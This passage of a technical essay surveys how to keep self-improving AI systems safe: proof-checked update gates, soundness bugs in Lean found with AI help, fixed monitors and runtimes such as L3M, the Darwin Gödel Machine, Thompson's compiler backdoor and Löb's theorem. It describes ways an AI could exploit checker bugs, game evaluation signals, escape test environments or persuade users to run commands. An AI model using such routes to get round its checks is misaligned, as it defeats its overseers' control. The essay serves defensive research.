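Proofs can also be long because a program has many paths. Thirty if-statements in a row give about a billion paths, and Necula and Lee warn that proofs can in principle grow exponentially with the size of the program. An invariant halfway through splits the code into two pieces with 15 if-statements each, which leaves about 65,000 paths in total. This works only if the invariant states everything about the first half that the proof of the second half depends on.

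But refusing an update can do harm. The old version may meet the policy and still have a serious fault that the policy doesn't cover. If the update repairs that fault, refusing it keeps the faulty version running until the supplier finds a proof.

### What the policy leaves out

A packet filter that rejects every packet satisfies Necula and Lee's policy, like the version of `store` that never writes. Their model of the processor deliberately leaves out caches and timing, so a proof can't rule out timing leaks. The host's designers can add clauses for the omissions they think of.

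Other clauses depend on judgements that no formula can express. In the travel example, an AI model that both parties chose in advance rates the hotel from photos and reviews. The proof shows only that the recorded rating is at least 7, so a bad hotel can pass if flattering photographs mislead the model. Ciliberto and colleagues accept that enforcement can't repair a badly written contract.

A self-improving system that searches for the highest-scoring update the policy permits will tend to find gaps in the policy whenever they raise the score. Much of what people want from an AI system, such as not misleading its users, has no precise clause in the policy.

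### When the prover searches for bugs in the checker

A soundness bug lets a proof checker accept a proof of something false. One such bug can be enough to defeat any policy, because in standard logic every statement follows from a contradiction. If the bug lets a supplier prove that 0 = 1, the supplier can use that result to "prove" that any update is safe.

According to Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?*, people have found such bugs in many proof assistants, including Isabelle, which checks the seL4 proofs. In 2026, people began to find them with the help of AI. The release notes of Lean (2026) for 22 July credit Patrick Hulin with finding a bug in Lean's kernel, the core program that checks proofs, with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. To exploit it, an attacker had to run a program in the same process as the kernel. A host can prevent this by accepting only finished proofs and checking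 them separately from any code the supplier sends.

That precaution did not protect against a bug that the developers fixed six days later. Ramana Kumar had used AI assistance to produce a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about whole numbers. Lean accepted it, and so did Nanoda, an independent checker. The release notes of Lean (2026) for 28 July explain that the same proof could exploit both a bug in Lean's kernel and an unrelated bug in Nanoda. They add that the kernel bug also defeated the tool that Lean's developers recommend for checking possibly dishonest proofs.

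Checking a proof with a second program therefore protects better against accidents than against a prover that searches for bugs in the checkers. If each of two checkers wrongly accepted one faulty proof in a thousand, and their mistakes were independent, both would accept only one in a million. But a prover that searches for bugs needs to find just one in each checker and combine them in a single proof, so a second checker may only double its work.

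The checker also depends on the code around it. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) presents a short bogus proof that Lean accepted because of a fault in a text-handling function outside the kernel. The company found the fault while using GPT-5.6 to review code. *Who watches the watchers* (2026) reports a memory error in Lean's runtime, the low-level code that supports every running Lean program. Proofs about those programs don't cover the runtime.

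In these cases people used AI as a tool and published what they found. Rute (2025) wrote in December that AI had so far only rarely exploited quirks of Lean to make a proof look believable. An AI system trained to get its updates accepted would have a stronger incentive to exploit them, and its false proofs would attract less attention. Anyone who hears that a famous conjecture has been settled will suspect a mistake, but a false proof of a routine claim, such as that update 40 stays within its memory, looks just like a true one.

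Even the Collatz proof was public for three days before Lean's developers received a report of the bug, according to their account as quoted by skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. They pushed a fix within an hour. A system that updated itself hourly could have gone through 72 versions in those three days.

A smaller checker has fewer places for bugs. Necula and Lee's checker was small enough that a sceptical programmer could write their own, although the procedure that computes the condition to be proved must also be correct. Later designs removed the need to trust much of that procedure by proving safety directly from a description of the processor, but this made the proofs more complicated.

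A host can also store every proof it accepts and recheck them all after somebody repairs the checker. Suppose the repaired checker rejects the proof for version 40 when version 45 is already running. If the proof for version 45 still passes, the running code meets the policy, because that proof is about version 45's own code. This conclusion fails if version 40 left behind data that violates version 45's precondition, or if it altered the checker, the policy or the stored proofs while it was running.

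## Holding an outer layer fixed while the rest changes

A supplier who can't find a proof for an update can sometimes add a small layer of run-time checks and prove an invariant of that layer instead. If the layer covers everything that matters and stays the same, the code behind it can change without new proofs. The filter that blanks out every "!" works this way.

### Walls and monitors

The most familiar layer of this kind is memory isolation. Each time a program reads or writes memory, the processor looks up the address in a table that only the operating-system kernel can change. If the table doesn't give the program access, the processor blocks the operation and hands control to the kernel. One program can't overwrite another's private memory because the table gives no other program write access to it, and no program can write to the table. Both conditions hold whatever the programs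 do, so a program can rewrite all its own instructions without weakening the guarantee.

Software fault isolation, which dates from the early 1990s, achieves something similar by adding instructions to untrusted code. Suppose a plug-in may write only to hexadecimal addresses 20000 to 2FFFF. Before each write, an added instruction changes the first of the address's five digits to 2. A write to 51234 then lands at 21234, inside the permitted region. The plug-in may get a wrong result, but it can't damage anything outside the region. This works only if the plug-in can't rewrite its own code or jump past the added instructions, so self-modifying code is easier to confine with the processor's table.

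A monitor checks each of a program's actions before it takes effect and can block an action because of what the program did earlier. For example, to enforce the rule "never use the network after reading the password file", the monitor only has to record whether the program has read the file.

Fred Schneider, a computer scientist at Cornell, showed in 2000 that monitors of this kind can enforce only safety properties, which require that something bad never happens. When a program violates such a property, one action is the first to break it, and a monitor can refuse that action.

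A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens, for example that every request gets an answer. A program that has been silent for an hour hasn't violated this property, because it may still answer, so the monitor never has a particular action to refuse. A deadline makes the property checkable, but refusing actions still can't produce the missing answer. The monitor would need to send its own answer when the time runs out, such as an error message.

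Nor can a monitor make a program do its job well, because a program that does nothing breaks no rule about forbidden actions.

### A driver that can only make proposals

Hu, Goel and Bindschaedler (2026), in *Don't Trust the Code, Check Its Effects*, apply a monitor to code that a language model keeps rewriting. Their example is a disk driver, the program that turns the kernel's requests into commands for the disk. A model generates a new driver for each machine, and the design assumes that the model may be malicious. The driver has no access to the disk. A fixed program, the mediator, sends all the commands:

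1. The kernel asks for eight blocks of data to be written from buffer B, starting at block 100. The mediator keeps a copy of this request and passes it to the driver.
2. The driver asks which slots in the disk's queue are free. With the answer it receives a token that it can't forge and can use only once.
3. The driver proposes a command and hands back the token.
4. The mediator compares the command with the kernel's request. The operation, starting block, length and buffer must all match, and the driver may choose only among the free slots.
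5. If everything matches, the mediator sends the command to the disk and records the result.

Suppose the driver tries to write to block 200. The mediator blocks the command because the kernel's request was for block 100. A check on permissions alone would allow the command, since buffer B is permitted and block 200 exists, and the write would destroy whatever block 200 held.

The intended guarantee is that the disk never receives a sequence of commands that the specification forbids. It doesn't cover timing, mistakes in the specification, or liveness, since a hostile driver can propose nothing. But unlike a proof about one version of the driver, it would still hold however many times the driver is regenerated. Hu and colleagues have not built the mediator, proved it correct or measured its overhead, and they think it's reasonable to doubt that drivers can be checked this way with low enough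 overhead.

Their more general contribution is a list of six conditions for this kind of checking. Three concern the actions themselves:

- A single action must show which operation it belongs to.
- The monitor must be able to see everything the rule depends on.
- It must be able to tell which actions belong together when several operations run at once.

The others concern the engineering around the actions. The actions must be the only route to the outside world, each action must have a known list of possible results, and saving data so that it survives a crash must be an explicit action.

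A file system checked at the level of disk blocks fails the first condition. The same block write could create a folder, delete one or corrupt the disk, and the monitor would have to reconstruct much of the file system to determine which. Checking requests such as "create this folder" avoids the problem.

AI agents raise the same difficulty. A request to refund 40 euros to customer 17 is easy to check, but a long shell command or a series of mouse clicks with the same effect is not. So whether a fixed layer can govern an agent depends partly on what kinds of actions the agent's designers allow.

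### Treating the model as if it could do anything

Moon and Varshney (2026), in *Containment Verification*, apply the idea to an agent framework, the software that turns a model's output into actions. They verified PocketFlow, a minimal framework, using Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. They represented the model as a procedure with no body, so the proof has to cover any action of the permitted types that the model might return. The proof doesn't depend on the model's weights or training, so the guarantee holds after retraining, and even for a model that tries to break the rules.

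The proof shows that an abstract state machine obeys the policy for every possible sequence of actions, and that every step of the framework matches a step of that machine. It is a simulation argument like those used to verify compilers, except that it covers every action instead of every source program. A pipeline of language models wrote the specification and the proof, with a barrier meant to stop it from producing specifications that any code would satisfy.

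*Intent-Driven Computing* (McCann, 2026) explains how a system can enforce a refund limit despite Rice's theorem. No algorithm can decide for every program whether it will ever exceed the limit, but checking one proposed refund only requires comparing two numbers. Programs in McCann's language can compute anything, but they can affect the outside world only by submitting such proposals to a runtime, which allows each one, denies it or refers it to a person, and records the decision.

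McCann accepts that checks on finite data are trivially decidable. He considers the real achievement to be a language in which programs can affect the outside world only through those checks. He reports 454 theorems checked in Rocq. He relies on random testing to link his formal model to the working implementation, and more than 70,000 tests found no disagreements between them.

Both approaches rely on people to write the policy, and people may not think of every rule it needs. If the only rule is a limit of 500 euros per refund, an agent could pay the same fraudster 400 euros ten times. A limit on the total per customer would stop this.

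### L3M: new tools, same permissions

An agent that improves itself may also add tools that nobody foresaw. *L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) describes an Amazon runtime for agents that do this. The runtime and the tools its agents add are written in Lean. A person gives the first agent a grant listing what it may use, such as certain folders and websites. When the agent starts, L3M creates a token for each permission in the grant. Every operation on files, the network or other programs requires a token.

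Suppose an agent keeps searching a folder for comments marked TODO. It can write a small program for the task, which becomes a new tool when the agent next starts. The program has to declare that it reads files. If it also contains code to fetch a web page but doesn't declare network access, Lean's type checker rejects it. If it declares network access but the agent has no network token, L3M doesn't offer the tool to the model. A malicious instruction hidden in a document can still change what the model tries to do, but it can't add a permission.

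Eisenach and colleagues prove properties of the code that L3M runs, and state what each one leaves open:

| Subject | What they prove | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| File paths | A path can't climb out of the agent's folders | The proof covers the path's text; L3M checks links to other folders at run time |
| Delegation | A child agent's grant at creation never exceeds its parent's | A person can widen a grant later |
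| Budget | After one round of lending, a parent and its children can't together spend more than the parent had | Later loans and repayments need a further proof |
| New tools | An accepted program directly names only permitted operations | The proof assumes that Lean's processing of the source and the code behind each operation are correct |
| Undo | L3M can restore a recorded file edit exactly | The version-control system Git must return the bytes it stored |

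For example, a parent with 100 model calls might lend 30 to one child and 50 to another. It then has 20 left, and the three agents together can't exceed 100.

Eisenach and colleagues have no theorem about a whole session. They argue, but don't prove, that the separate checks together confine a malicious program. A check during the build prevents agents from forging tokens, but they don't prove that either. The trusted base includes Lean's kernel and compiler, six small C files and the whole Linux kernel.

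L3M's design also shows how a fixed layer can limit how much secret information leaks. One agent can read private source code but has no network access. A second agent can search the web but can't see the code, and the two communicate only by messages. If the first agent's messages always total exactly k bytes, the second can reveal at most 8k bits about the code, however much it sends. For a single 100-byte question, the limit is 800 bits. The calculation assumes that nothing else, including the timing of messages, carries information. L3M doesn't yet enforce such a limit.

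### What the restrictions cost

Eisenach and colleagues tested L3M on 37 tasks from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of agents' command-line work. All the agents used Claude Opus 5 and had three attempts at each task.

| Setup | Tasks solved within three attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Code, with permission checks switched off | 59.5% |
| L3M with a shell and no review | 41.7% |
| L3M with only tools whose effects it can undo or limit in advance | 27.0% |
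| The same, without tools the agent wrote itself | 24.3% |

L3M was untuned, which may explain much of the gap to Claude Code. The comparison within L3M is more informative, and it shows that restricting the tools reduced successes by about a third. Tools that the agents wrote for themselves helped them complete about one more task out of 37. The experiment therefore provides little evidence on whether the guarantees would limit an agent that gained a great deal from extending itself.

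In separate runs, a second model reviewed each shell command. The review made no clear difference to the success rate but required about 85 per cent more model calls. Only 2.4 per cent of the reviewed calls ended in a disagreement that a person would have had to settle.

An agent can also work on L3M's own source code. If its change breaks a theorem, the new version doesn't build unless the agent also weakens the theorem. Eisenach and colleagues therefore want someone other than the agent to control the specification and the evaluation criteria.

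### Proof agents that rewrite themselves

*Self-Modifying Lean Proof Agents with Verifier-Grounded Benchmark Coevolution* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) keeps the standard of success fixed in this way for agents that try to prove mathematical theorems in Lean. An agent can rewrite its prompts, its tools, its method of searching for proofs and even the code that decides what to rewrite next, but it can't change the runtime that checks its results.

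The runtime checks each proof itself and ignores the agent's report of success. It joins the proof to the original statement before checking it, so the agent can't prove an easier theorem instead. It rejects `sorry`, which makes Lean accept an unfinished proof, and commands that could introduce a different theorem. The agent's code runs in a separate process on a copy of its files, and the runtime reverts or rejects any change to itself.

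After 15 generations, the best agent solved 45.1 per cent of 244 problems not used to select agents, up from 12.7 per cent for the first agent. During that run, the system replaced tasks that every agent had solved, often with harder ones. A comparison run with a fixed set of tasks reached 32.0 per cent. Each figure comes from a single run, so chance may account for some of the difference.

The most successful agents learned to check that a lemma exists before citing it, and to repair proofs using Lean's error messages. One line of agents tried to search for lemmas by starting extra processes, which the runtime forbids. A descendant dropped that code and then solved only 13.2 per cent of its training tasks.

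Progress was also uneven. An agent from generation 9 solved 11.9 per cent of the held-out problems, fewer than the first agent did. The fixed runtime is meant only to ensure that counted proofs are real, so it doesn't prevent a later agent from being worse.

Even the first assurance depends on Lean checking proofs correctly. If an agent exploited a bug like the one behind the false Collatz disproof, its false proof would count as a success, and selection would favour its descendants. Theorem proving also suits this method unusually well because every task comes with a formal specification, which few of the jobs people give to agents have.

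### Accepting changes on test scores

Developers usually rely on tests where no formal judge exists. The Darwin Gödel Machine (2025) is named after Schmidhuber's design but doesn't require a proof. Its agents rewrite their own code, and the system tests each new version on programming benchmarks and stores it in an archive. Versions with high scores and few descendants are most likely to produce the next one. Li and colleagues use a form of this rule in which a version's weight is its score divided by one plus its number of children. A version that scores 0.4 and has three children gets a weight of 0.1, while one that scores 0.3 and has no children gets 0.3. This gives a weaker version a chance to lead to a stronger one later.

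The Darwin Gödel Machine paper reports that an agent gamed an evaluation signal instead of fixing the problem the signal was meant to detect.

Even accurate scores can become out of date. *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether programs still respect permissions after many rounds of editing. Language models edited programs that started out correct, usually to make them cheaper to run. The models never changed, so this was not literally self-improvement, but each version of a program inherited the earlier edits.

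In one task, a program has to check a user's permission before each action. An edited version saves the result and checks again only when the version number on the user's access token changes. This takes less computation and passes every test. The rules then change so that permission also depends on someone higher up, who can withdraw it without changing that number. The edited program keeps acting after permission is withdrawn, while the original remains correct because it checks every time.

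After such a change, 22 of 24 programs edited by GPT-5.6 Sol took unauthorised actions, while all the original programs remained correct. In another 48 histories, Zhang and colleagues used the archives and selection rules of two existing systems, one of them the Darwin Gödel Machine. When selection relied on the old scores, an unsafe program was still running in 22 histories after 100 edits, although each of those archives contained a correct one. When they updated the scores and let the search continue to 60 edits, every selected program passed the expanded tests, but new combinations of events still exposed three unsafe programs.

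The induction argument for update gates assumes that the old version meets the specification, so keeping it after rejecting an update is safe. A change in the rules can make that assumption false. The old version then needs checking too, and the system has to stop if no version passes. In 24 histories, a new requirement made every stored program unsafe, including the original. Pausing until a repair passed the tests prevented unauthorised actions, whereas keeping the old version allowed them for one generation.

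Zhang and colleagues also tried a fixed guard that checked permission at the moment of each action. They compared it with other ways of controlling the edits in 288 matched cases, with no change in the rules:

| Control | Unsafe final programs | Fully correct final programs | Running cost saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial tests at first, full tests from generation 4 | 65 | 193 | 60.9% |
| Guard on every action | 0 | 253 | 47.9% |
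| Full tests from the start | 0 | 288 | 43.4% |

The guard prevented all unauthorised actions, but 35 of the programs behind it failed to do permitted work correctly. This is expected, because a monitor can block a bad action but can't supply a missing one. Full testing also left no unsafe final programs, and all of them did permitted work correctly, though only for the kinds of event its designers had included. A guard with only the old rules would also have let through the unauthorised actions in the token example. Somebody has to update a fixed layer when the rules change, and until then it may enforce the wrong invariant.

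The systems differ in how much they leave open to change and in what supports their claims:

| System | What can change | What stays fixed | What is proved | What rests on tests or assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regenerated disk driver | The whole driver | The mediator and the specification | Nothing yet | The whole design |
| PocketFlow with a verified policy | The model and its prompts | The framework and the policy | Every modelled action obeys the policy | The agent has no other route to the outside world |
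| L3M | The agent's tools, its instructions and its reactions to events | The runtime and, for the agent, its own grant | Particular checks on files, grants, budgets and tools | The checks together confine a malicious program |
| Self-modifying Lean agents | Prompts, tools, search methods and the code that rewrites them | The runtime and Lean | Each theorem that Lean accepts | The runtime stays out of reach; later agents are better |
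| Darwin Gödel Machine | The agent's own code | The underlying model and the benchmarks | Nothing | Performance on the benchmarks |
| Edited programs behind a guard | The program that handles requests | The guard and the model that makes the edits | Nothing | Both safety and correctness |

### Getting past the layer

All these guarantees assume that the changing part cannot alter or bypass the fixed layer. Moon and Varshney state this as a condition because their proof doesn't cover the Python runtime, the sandbox, the operating system or the hardware. They point to Copy Fail, a Linux kernel flaw that went undiscovered for nearly a decade and let a program gain privileges it shouldn't have. An agent that exploited such a flaw might overwrite the verified framework in memory.

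A verified kernel would remove part of this risk, but permissions can reintroduce it. L3M's broadest grant includes a shell outside any sandbox. An agent with that shell could edit its own grant with one command, and the review of that command is the only safeguard.

In July 2026, AI agents got out of the test environments in which their developers were evaluating them.

Sandbox designers already plan for hostile code, so in this respect AI agents are like other untrusted software. But agents need more access to be useful. A browser plug-in can do its job with a small set of operations, while people want agents to use shells, websites and passwords. Every added permission gives the fixed layer more to check.

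Eisenach and colleagues acknowledge that no token controls what a model writes to its user, or what the user then does with it. An agent without network access could persuade its user to paste a command into a terminal, where it would run with the user's permissions.

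## When the system may replace its own checker

Every guarantee so far has depended on some part staying the same, such as an update gate, a proof checker or a runtime. But people replace those parts too. Lean's developers fixed bugs in its kernel twice in July 2026, and a self-improving system might eventually propose a faster checker, a new compiler to build it with, or new axioms. The old gate would then have to approve its own replacement, which is the strongest argument that the comparison with ordinary software no longer holds for self-improving systems.

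### A backdoor that no source code contains

A checker can change without anyone editing it, if somebody changes the compiler that builds it. In his Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Ken Thompson (1984) showed how well such a change can be hidden. He used the example of the C compiler, which is itself written in C, so each version compiles the next.

A compiler of this kind can contain information that its source code doesn't. Suppose programmers want `\v` to stand for the vertical tab, character 11. The first time, they have to write 11 in the compiler's source, because the existing compiler would reject `\v`. Once they have installed the new compiler, they can write `\v` there instead. Every later compiler gets the number from the compiler that built it, and the 11 no longer appears in the source.

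Thompson hid a backdoor in the same way:

1. He added code that recognises the Unix login program and compiles it so that it also accepts a password he knows.
2. He added code that recognises the compiler's own source and inserts both additions into the new compiler.
3. He compiled this source and installed the resulting binary.
4. He removed both additions from the source.

Anyone who then compiles the clean source gets a compiler with the backdoor, and that compiler puts the backdoor into the login program. Thompson concluded that no amount of source-level checking protects against untrusted code, and added that he could have made the same attack through an assembler or a processor's microcode.

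The induction for self-compiling compilers starts by assuming that the first executable behaves as its source describes. Thompson's attack makes that assumption false, so a valid correctness proof for the source does not show that the running program is correct. If he had targeted a proof checker instead of the login program, the checker could have accepted an invalid proof of his choice even though its source passed every review.

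According to *Trusting Trust*, a set of notes on the lecture, Thompson has confirmed that he carried out the attack inside his organisation. A colleague in another department noticed that the compiler grew by one byte each time it compiled itself, and rebuilt it from assembly language, which happened to remove the backdoor. The compiler grew because of a small mistake in Thompson's code, which a more careful attacker would have avoided.

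### Checking the binary

In 2009 David A. Wheeler published a systematic test called diverse double-compiling. It needs the suspect binary A, the source S that A supposedly came from, and an unrelated compiler C.

1. Compile S with C to get X. The bytes of X differ from those of A, because C translates programs differently, but X should behave as S describes.
2. Compile S with X to get Y.
3. Compare Y with A.

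If A has no backdoor and reproduces itself when it compiles S, then A and Y are both the result of compiling S with a compiler that behaves as S describes. They should be identical byte for byte, provided that compilation is deterministic. A backdoor in A shows up as a difference, even if C has backdoors of its own, unless C also recognises S and inserts the same one. It is reasonable to assume that C doesn't do this if the two compilers come from rival teams, but the assumption is weaker if the same AI system has edited both.

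Another approach is to start from a program small enough to inspect by hand and build every later tool from source. In 2023 the developers of Guix, a collection of free software, reported that they could build it from a 357-byte program, although the build still ran on an existing operating system.

Engineers can also prove the binary itself correct, as CakeML's developers did. CakeML's *Verified Proof Checking* describes checkers with guarantees that extend to their machine code, so a compromised compiler can't break those guarantees undetected. The trusted base still includes the machine model, the specifications, the HOL4 proof assistant and the computer that runs HOL4. An attacker would therefore have to compromise the tools that HOL4 depends on.

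Running a checker on a proof of its own correctness adds little evidence that the checker is correct. Yampolskiy notes that a verifier might contain an error that makes it wrongly certify itself. For example, a checker that accepts everything would accept a supposed proof that it is sound.

### Löb's theorem

Even a bug-free checker faces a logical difficulty when it must approve another checker. Let T be a theory, meaning a list of axioms with rules of inference, that includes ordinary arithmetic. Proofs are finite strings and can be coded as numbers, so T can express statements about its own proofs. The notation □P stands for the statement "T proves P".

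It would be natural to expect T to prove □P → P, which says that if T proves P, then P is true. The logician Martin Löb showed in 1955 that this almost never happens. If T proves □P → P, then T already proves P. The proof uses Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, by which no consistent theory of this kind can prove its own consistency:

1. Suppose T proves □P → P.
2. Let T* be T with the extra axiom that P is false. Then T* proves that □P is false as well, so T* proves that T does not prove P.
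3. If T does not prove P, then adding "P is false" to T causes no contradiction. T* can carry out this reasoning, so T* proves its own consistency.
4. By Gödel's theorem, T* is inconsistent.
5. The assumption that P is false therefore leads to a contradiction in T, which amounts to a proof of P in T.

### Why the obvious proof fails

Yudkowsky's *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* announced a 2013 paper in which he and Marcello Herreshoff applied this to AI. They studied "tiling" agents, which approve the construction of agents very similar to themselves, so that the design repeats like tiles on a floor. The most direct way to formalise such agents fails, a problem they named the Löbian obstacle.

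We can derive it using the buffer from the earlier examples. Let safe(v) mean that program v never writes outside entries 0 to 15. Agent A installs a program only if it has a proof in T that the program is safe. Suppose A can hand over to agent B, which follows the same rule with the same T but searches for proofs faster. To follow its own rule, A needs a proof in T that everything B will ever install is safe.

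1. From B's code, T proves that if B installs v, then □safe(v).
2. A needs T to prove that if B installs v, then safe(v). It needs this for every v, because it can't predict what B will install.
3. The missing link is □safe(v) → safe(v), for every v.
4. Let v be the function `store` without its range check. If T proves the link for this v, then by Löb's theorem T proves safe(v).
5. T also proves that safe(v) is false, since a call with i = 16 writes outside the buffer. So T is inconsistent.

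A consistent T therefore can't supply the link for every v. It supplies the link wherever it already proves safe(v), but then A would have to check each program itself and would gain nothing from B's faster search. The obstacle remains even if B is an exact copy of A.

The derivation gives no reason to think B is dangerous. If everything T proves is true, B installs only safe programs. A person who accepts T can see this at once, and all that is missing is a proof of it inside T.

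The obstacle also applies only to gates that accept a program because T proves something about it. T can prove that no program accepted by the filter gate described earlier outputs "!", without relying on any statement about T's own proofs. An agent that relies on T can therefore approve a successor with a filter gate, or a successor whose proof rules are weak enough for T to prove them sound.

### Ways round the obstacle

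The most direct workaround is to repeat that last step. If T0 is the starting theory, T1 is T0 plus every axiom of the form "if T0 proves P, then P". T2 extends T1 in the same way, and so on. An agent that uses T100 can approve a successor that uses T99, which can approve one that uses T98. After 100 handovers, the agent uses T0 and can't approve another of its kind.

Each generation reasons with a slightly weaker theory than the one before, which is odd for a self-improving system. The practical limit seems mild, though. An agent that started at level 1,000,000 and replaced its checker every hour would take 114 years to run out of levels, and updates that leave the checker unchanged don't use any.

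Parametric polymorphism, a variant from the same line of research, lets every generation use the same theory. The theory includes a symbol k for a whole number whose value the axioms leave open, and a rule that if k is greater than 0 and the theory proves a statement about k, then that statement is true of k − 1. Suppose B acts only on proofs that everything will stay safe for the next k steps. A can then conclude that everything will stay safe for k − 1 steps after the handover. If A also proves that the handover itself is safe, that covers all k steps A had to prove safe.

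Someone outside the system can show by induction that the axioms hold whatever number k stands for, so the guarantee has no time limit. But the theory itself can't even prove that k is greater than 0. The theory also works badly for goals such as "the tank will eventually be full", which have no set number of steps to count down.

*Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL* (Benja Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar, 2015) brought a related idea closer to working software. HOL is the logic that HOL4 uses. One reviewer in Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) observed that the work formalised a proof system inside HOL but apparently included no checker that could run there. Self-updating programs would need such a checker.

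A more radical option is to weaken arithmetic. The logician Dan Willard constructed theories that can prove their own consistency because they are too weak for Gödel's theorem to apply. For example, they can't prove that every two numbers have a product. This seems like a serious limitation, since proofs about real programs use multiplication all the time.

### Agents that estimate instead of proving

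Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) build on this in *Understanding Trust*, using agents that maximize expected utility. They say that an agent trusts its later self if it would not prefer to modify that later self, given the chance.

Their first theorem concerns an agent that chooses its whole policy, a list of what to do in every situation, in a single calculation. For every policy that includes self-modification, another policy produces the same outward behaviour without it. If utility depends only on outward behaviour, the two are equally good, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself.

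Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying, because an agent that decides everything at once never has to trust a later decision, whereas realistic agents decide as they go. The paper's second theorem covers an agent that chooses one action at a time, but the proof requires the assumption that the agent's choices don't fail to coordinate. In the paper's example of such a failure, the agent chooses a red or a green button twice and forgets the first choice before making the second. It gets $10 for green both times, $5 for red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that its other choice is red, red is worth $4.50 on average and green only $1. It may therefore choose red both times and get only $5, so it would have reason to rewrite itself to choose green both times.

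The theorem assumes that such traps don't occur, an assumption Demski and colleagues themselves call "bold and unjustifiable". They later replace it with narrower ones, and describe all their results as mathematical sketches.

The assumption that only outward behaviour matters is a particular problem for self-improvement, because it treats two checkers that always give the same verdict as equally good, even if one is a thousand times faster. Speed is one of the main reasons to replace a checker. The theorems also concern what an agent prefers. An agent could be content with its present design and still make a mistake when it edits its code, so the theorems can't replace a proof that a particular new checker is sound.

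### One logic for the whole history

Chlipala proposes avoiding the Löbian obstacle by fixing one formal system at the start, including the syntax of its proofs and an algorithm for checking them. Every later product of self-improvement must come with a proof in that system. Because the logic never changes, nobody has to prove that a new one is consistent.

This works if someone outside the system accepts T and the system can't remove the check. Each update then needs a proof of safe(v) for one particular v, and Löb's theorem doesn't prevent such a proof. The induction for a sound gate covers the whole sequence of updates and assumes that whatever T proves is true. The people who installed the gate make that assumption, so T doesn't have to prove it. They rely on T in the same way when they accept a verified compiler.

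Chlipala also allows a weaker condition that requires only a proof that a proof exists, so T proves □safe(v) instead of safe(v). The outside party then has to rely on T twice, first to conclude that the proof exists and then to conclude that what it proves is true. Someone who already accepts T can take both steps, but T can't in general take the second step itself.

His answer does not help an agent that must justify the handover by its own reasoning. Agent A was such an agent, because it could act only on a proof in T about the consequences. Schmidhuber's Gödel machine seems to be another, since it must prove that a rewrite is worthwhile over a future that includes later proofs and rewrites. A designer could add a rule that permits any successor with the same gate. The agent would follow this rule without being able to derive it from its goal, and that is enough for safety if the agent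 can't delete the rule.

His answer also doesn't help a system that needs stronger axioms. The theory T plus "T is consistent" proves at least one statement that T doesn't, and it has far shorter proofs of some theorems. But T can't prove that this stronger theory is consistent, because that would also prove T's own consistency. A gate that accepts only proofs in T therefore can't be used to justify adopting the stronger theory.

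### Milawa, a prover that replaces its own checker

Software that replaces its own checker under a fixed logic already exists. One example is Milawa, a theorem prover that Jared Davis developed for a logic of recursive functions. Davis's project page *Milawa* describes a chain of checkers that starts with checker A, which is short enough for people to verify by reading it. A then verifies a more powerful checker B, B verifies C, and so on.

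Davis and Myreen (2015) explain in *The reflective Milawa theorem prover is sound* why the later checkers are useful. The original checker accepts only proofs that spell out every step, which are enormous. The proof of one lemma, that a list is always larger than any of its elements, contained 4.7 million pairs of data. Later checkers accept larger steps, such as rewriting an expression with a known equation. When Milawa starts, it moves through levels 2 to 11, and the last level can run whole proof strategies.

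The command `switch` installs a new checker. Before the kernel carries it out, the user must have proved a formula called the fidelity claim:

*Whenever the new checker accepts a proof of a formula, there is a proof of the same formula that the original checker accepts.*

One of the original rules allows a step from any formula B to "A or B". Suppose a new checker lets the user go from C to "A or (B or C)" in a single step. Proving its fidelity means showing that two old steps always give the same result, the first going from C to "B or C" and the second from "B or C" to "A or (B or C)".

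Milawa avoids the Löbian obstacle because the fidelity claim relates one kind of proof to another. It doesn't mention truth, so Milawa's logic never has to prove □P → P. The argument that every checker in the chain is faithful to the original is again an induction:

1. The original checker is faithful to itself.
2. Suppose the current checker is faithful, and it accepts the fidelity claim for the next one. Then the original checker would accept some proof of that claim.
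3. Whatever the original checker accepts is true, so the claim is true and the next checker is faithful.

Step 3 is the premise that Milawa's logic can't prove about itself. Davis and Myreen proved it from outside, in HOL4. They showed that the logic is sound, that the kernel's 1,700 lines of Lisp implement it faithfully, and that Jitawa, a runtime they wrote for the purpose, executes the kernel correctly. Together these results establish, at the level of machine code, that Milawa never proves a false statement, however anyone uses `switch`.

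The user defines a new checker as a function, so the function that runs must match the one in the proof. When the kernel accepts a definition, it gives the Lisp runtime a matching one to execute, and it prevents users from redefining kernel functions. It also requires a proof that every recursive function terminates. Otherwise a user could define f(x) = 1 + f(x), which contradicts the theorem that no a equals 1 + a.

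Milawa's runtime, Jitawa, contains a just-in-time compiler, so the system combines self-modifying code with a replaceable checker, and a single guarantee covers both. Myreen and Davis had earlier reported that Jitawa could complete a 4-gigabyte Milawa proof effort.

The guarantee assumes that HOL4 is correct, that the model of part of the x86 instruction set is accurate, that the hardware works, and that an unverified 200-line C program correctly allocates memory before the verified code starts. Milawa's user interface is outside the trusted base. It lets users skip proofs while they experiment, but the kernel checks the finished result.

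Milawa's self-improvement is narrow because the later checkers allow shorter proofs but no new theorems. The fidelity claim also doesn't require a new checker to be useful. A checker that rejects everything satisfies the claim, and Milawa could never accept another proof after switching to that checker.

### Changes that need an outside decision

The fidelity claim suggests a general test for changes to a gate. If the new gate accepts only what the old one could have accepted, the old gate can check a proof of that. If the new gate accepts more, someone else has to decide whether the additions are acceptable.

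| Proposed change | What someone has to show | Can the old gate check it? |
|---|---|---|
| New compiler for the checker | The new binary behaves as the checker's source describes | Yes, with a proof about the binary |
| Faster checker for the same logic | It accepts only what the original could prove | Yes, as in Milawa |
| Stricter specification, such as entries 0 to 7 instead of 0 to 15 | The new specification implies the old one | Yes |
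| Looser specification | People still want what it permits | No |
| Stronger axioms | The new axioms are true | No |

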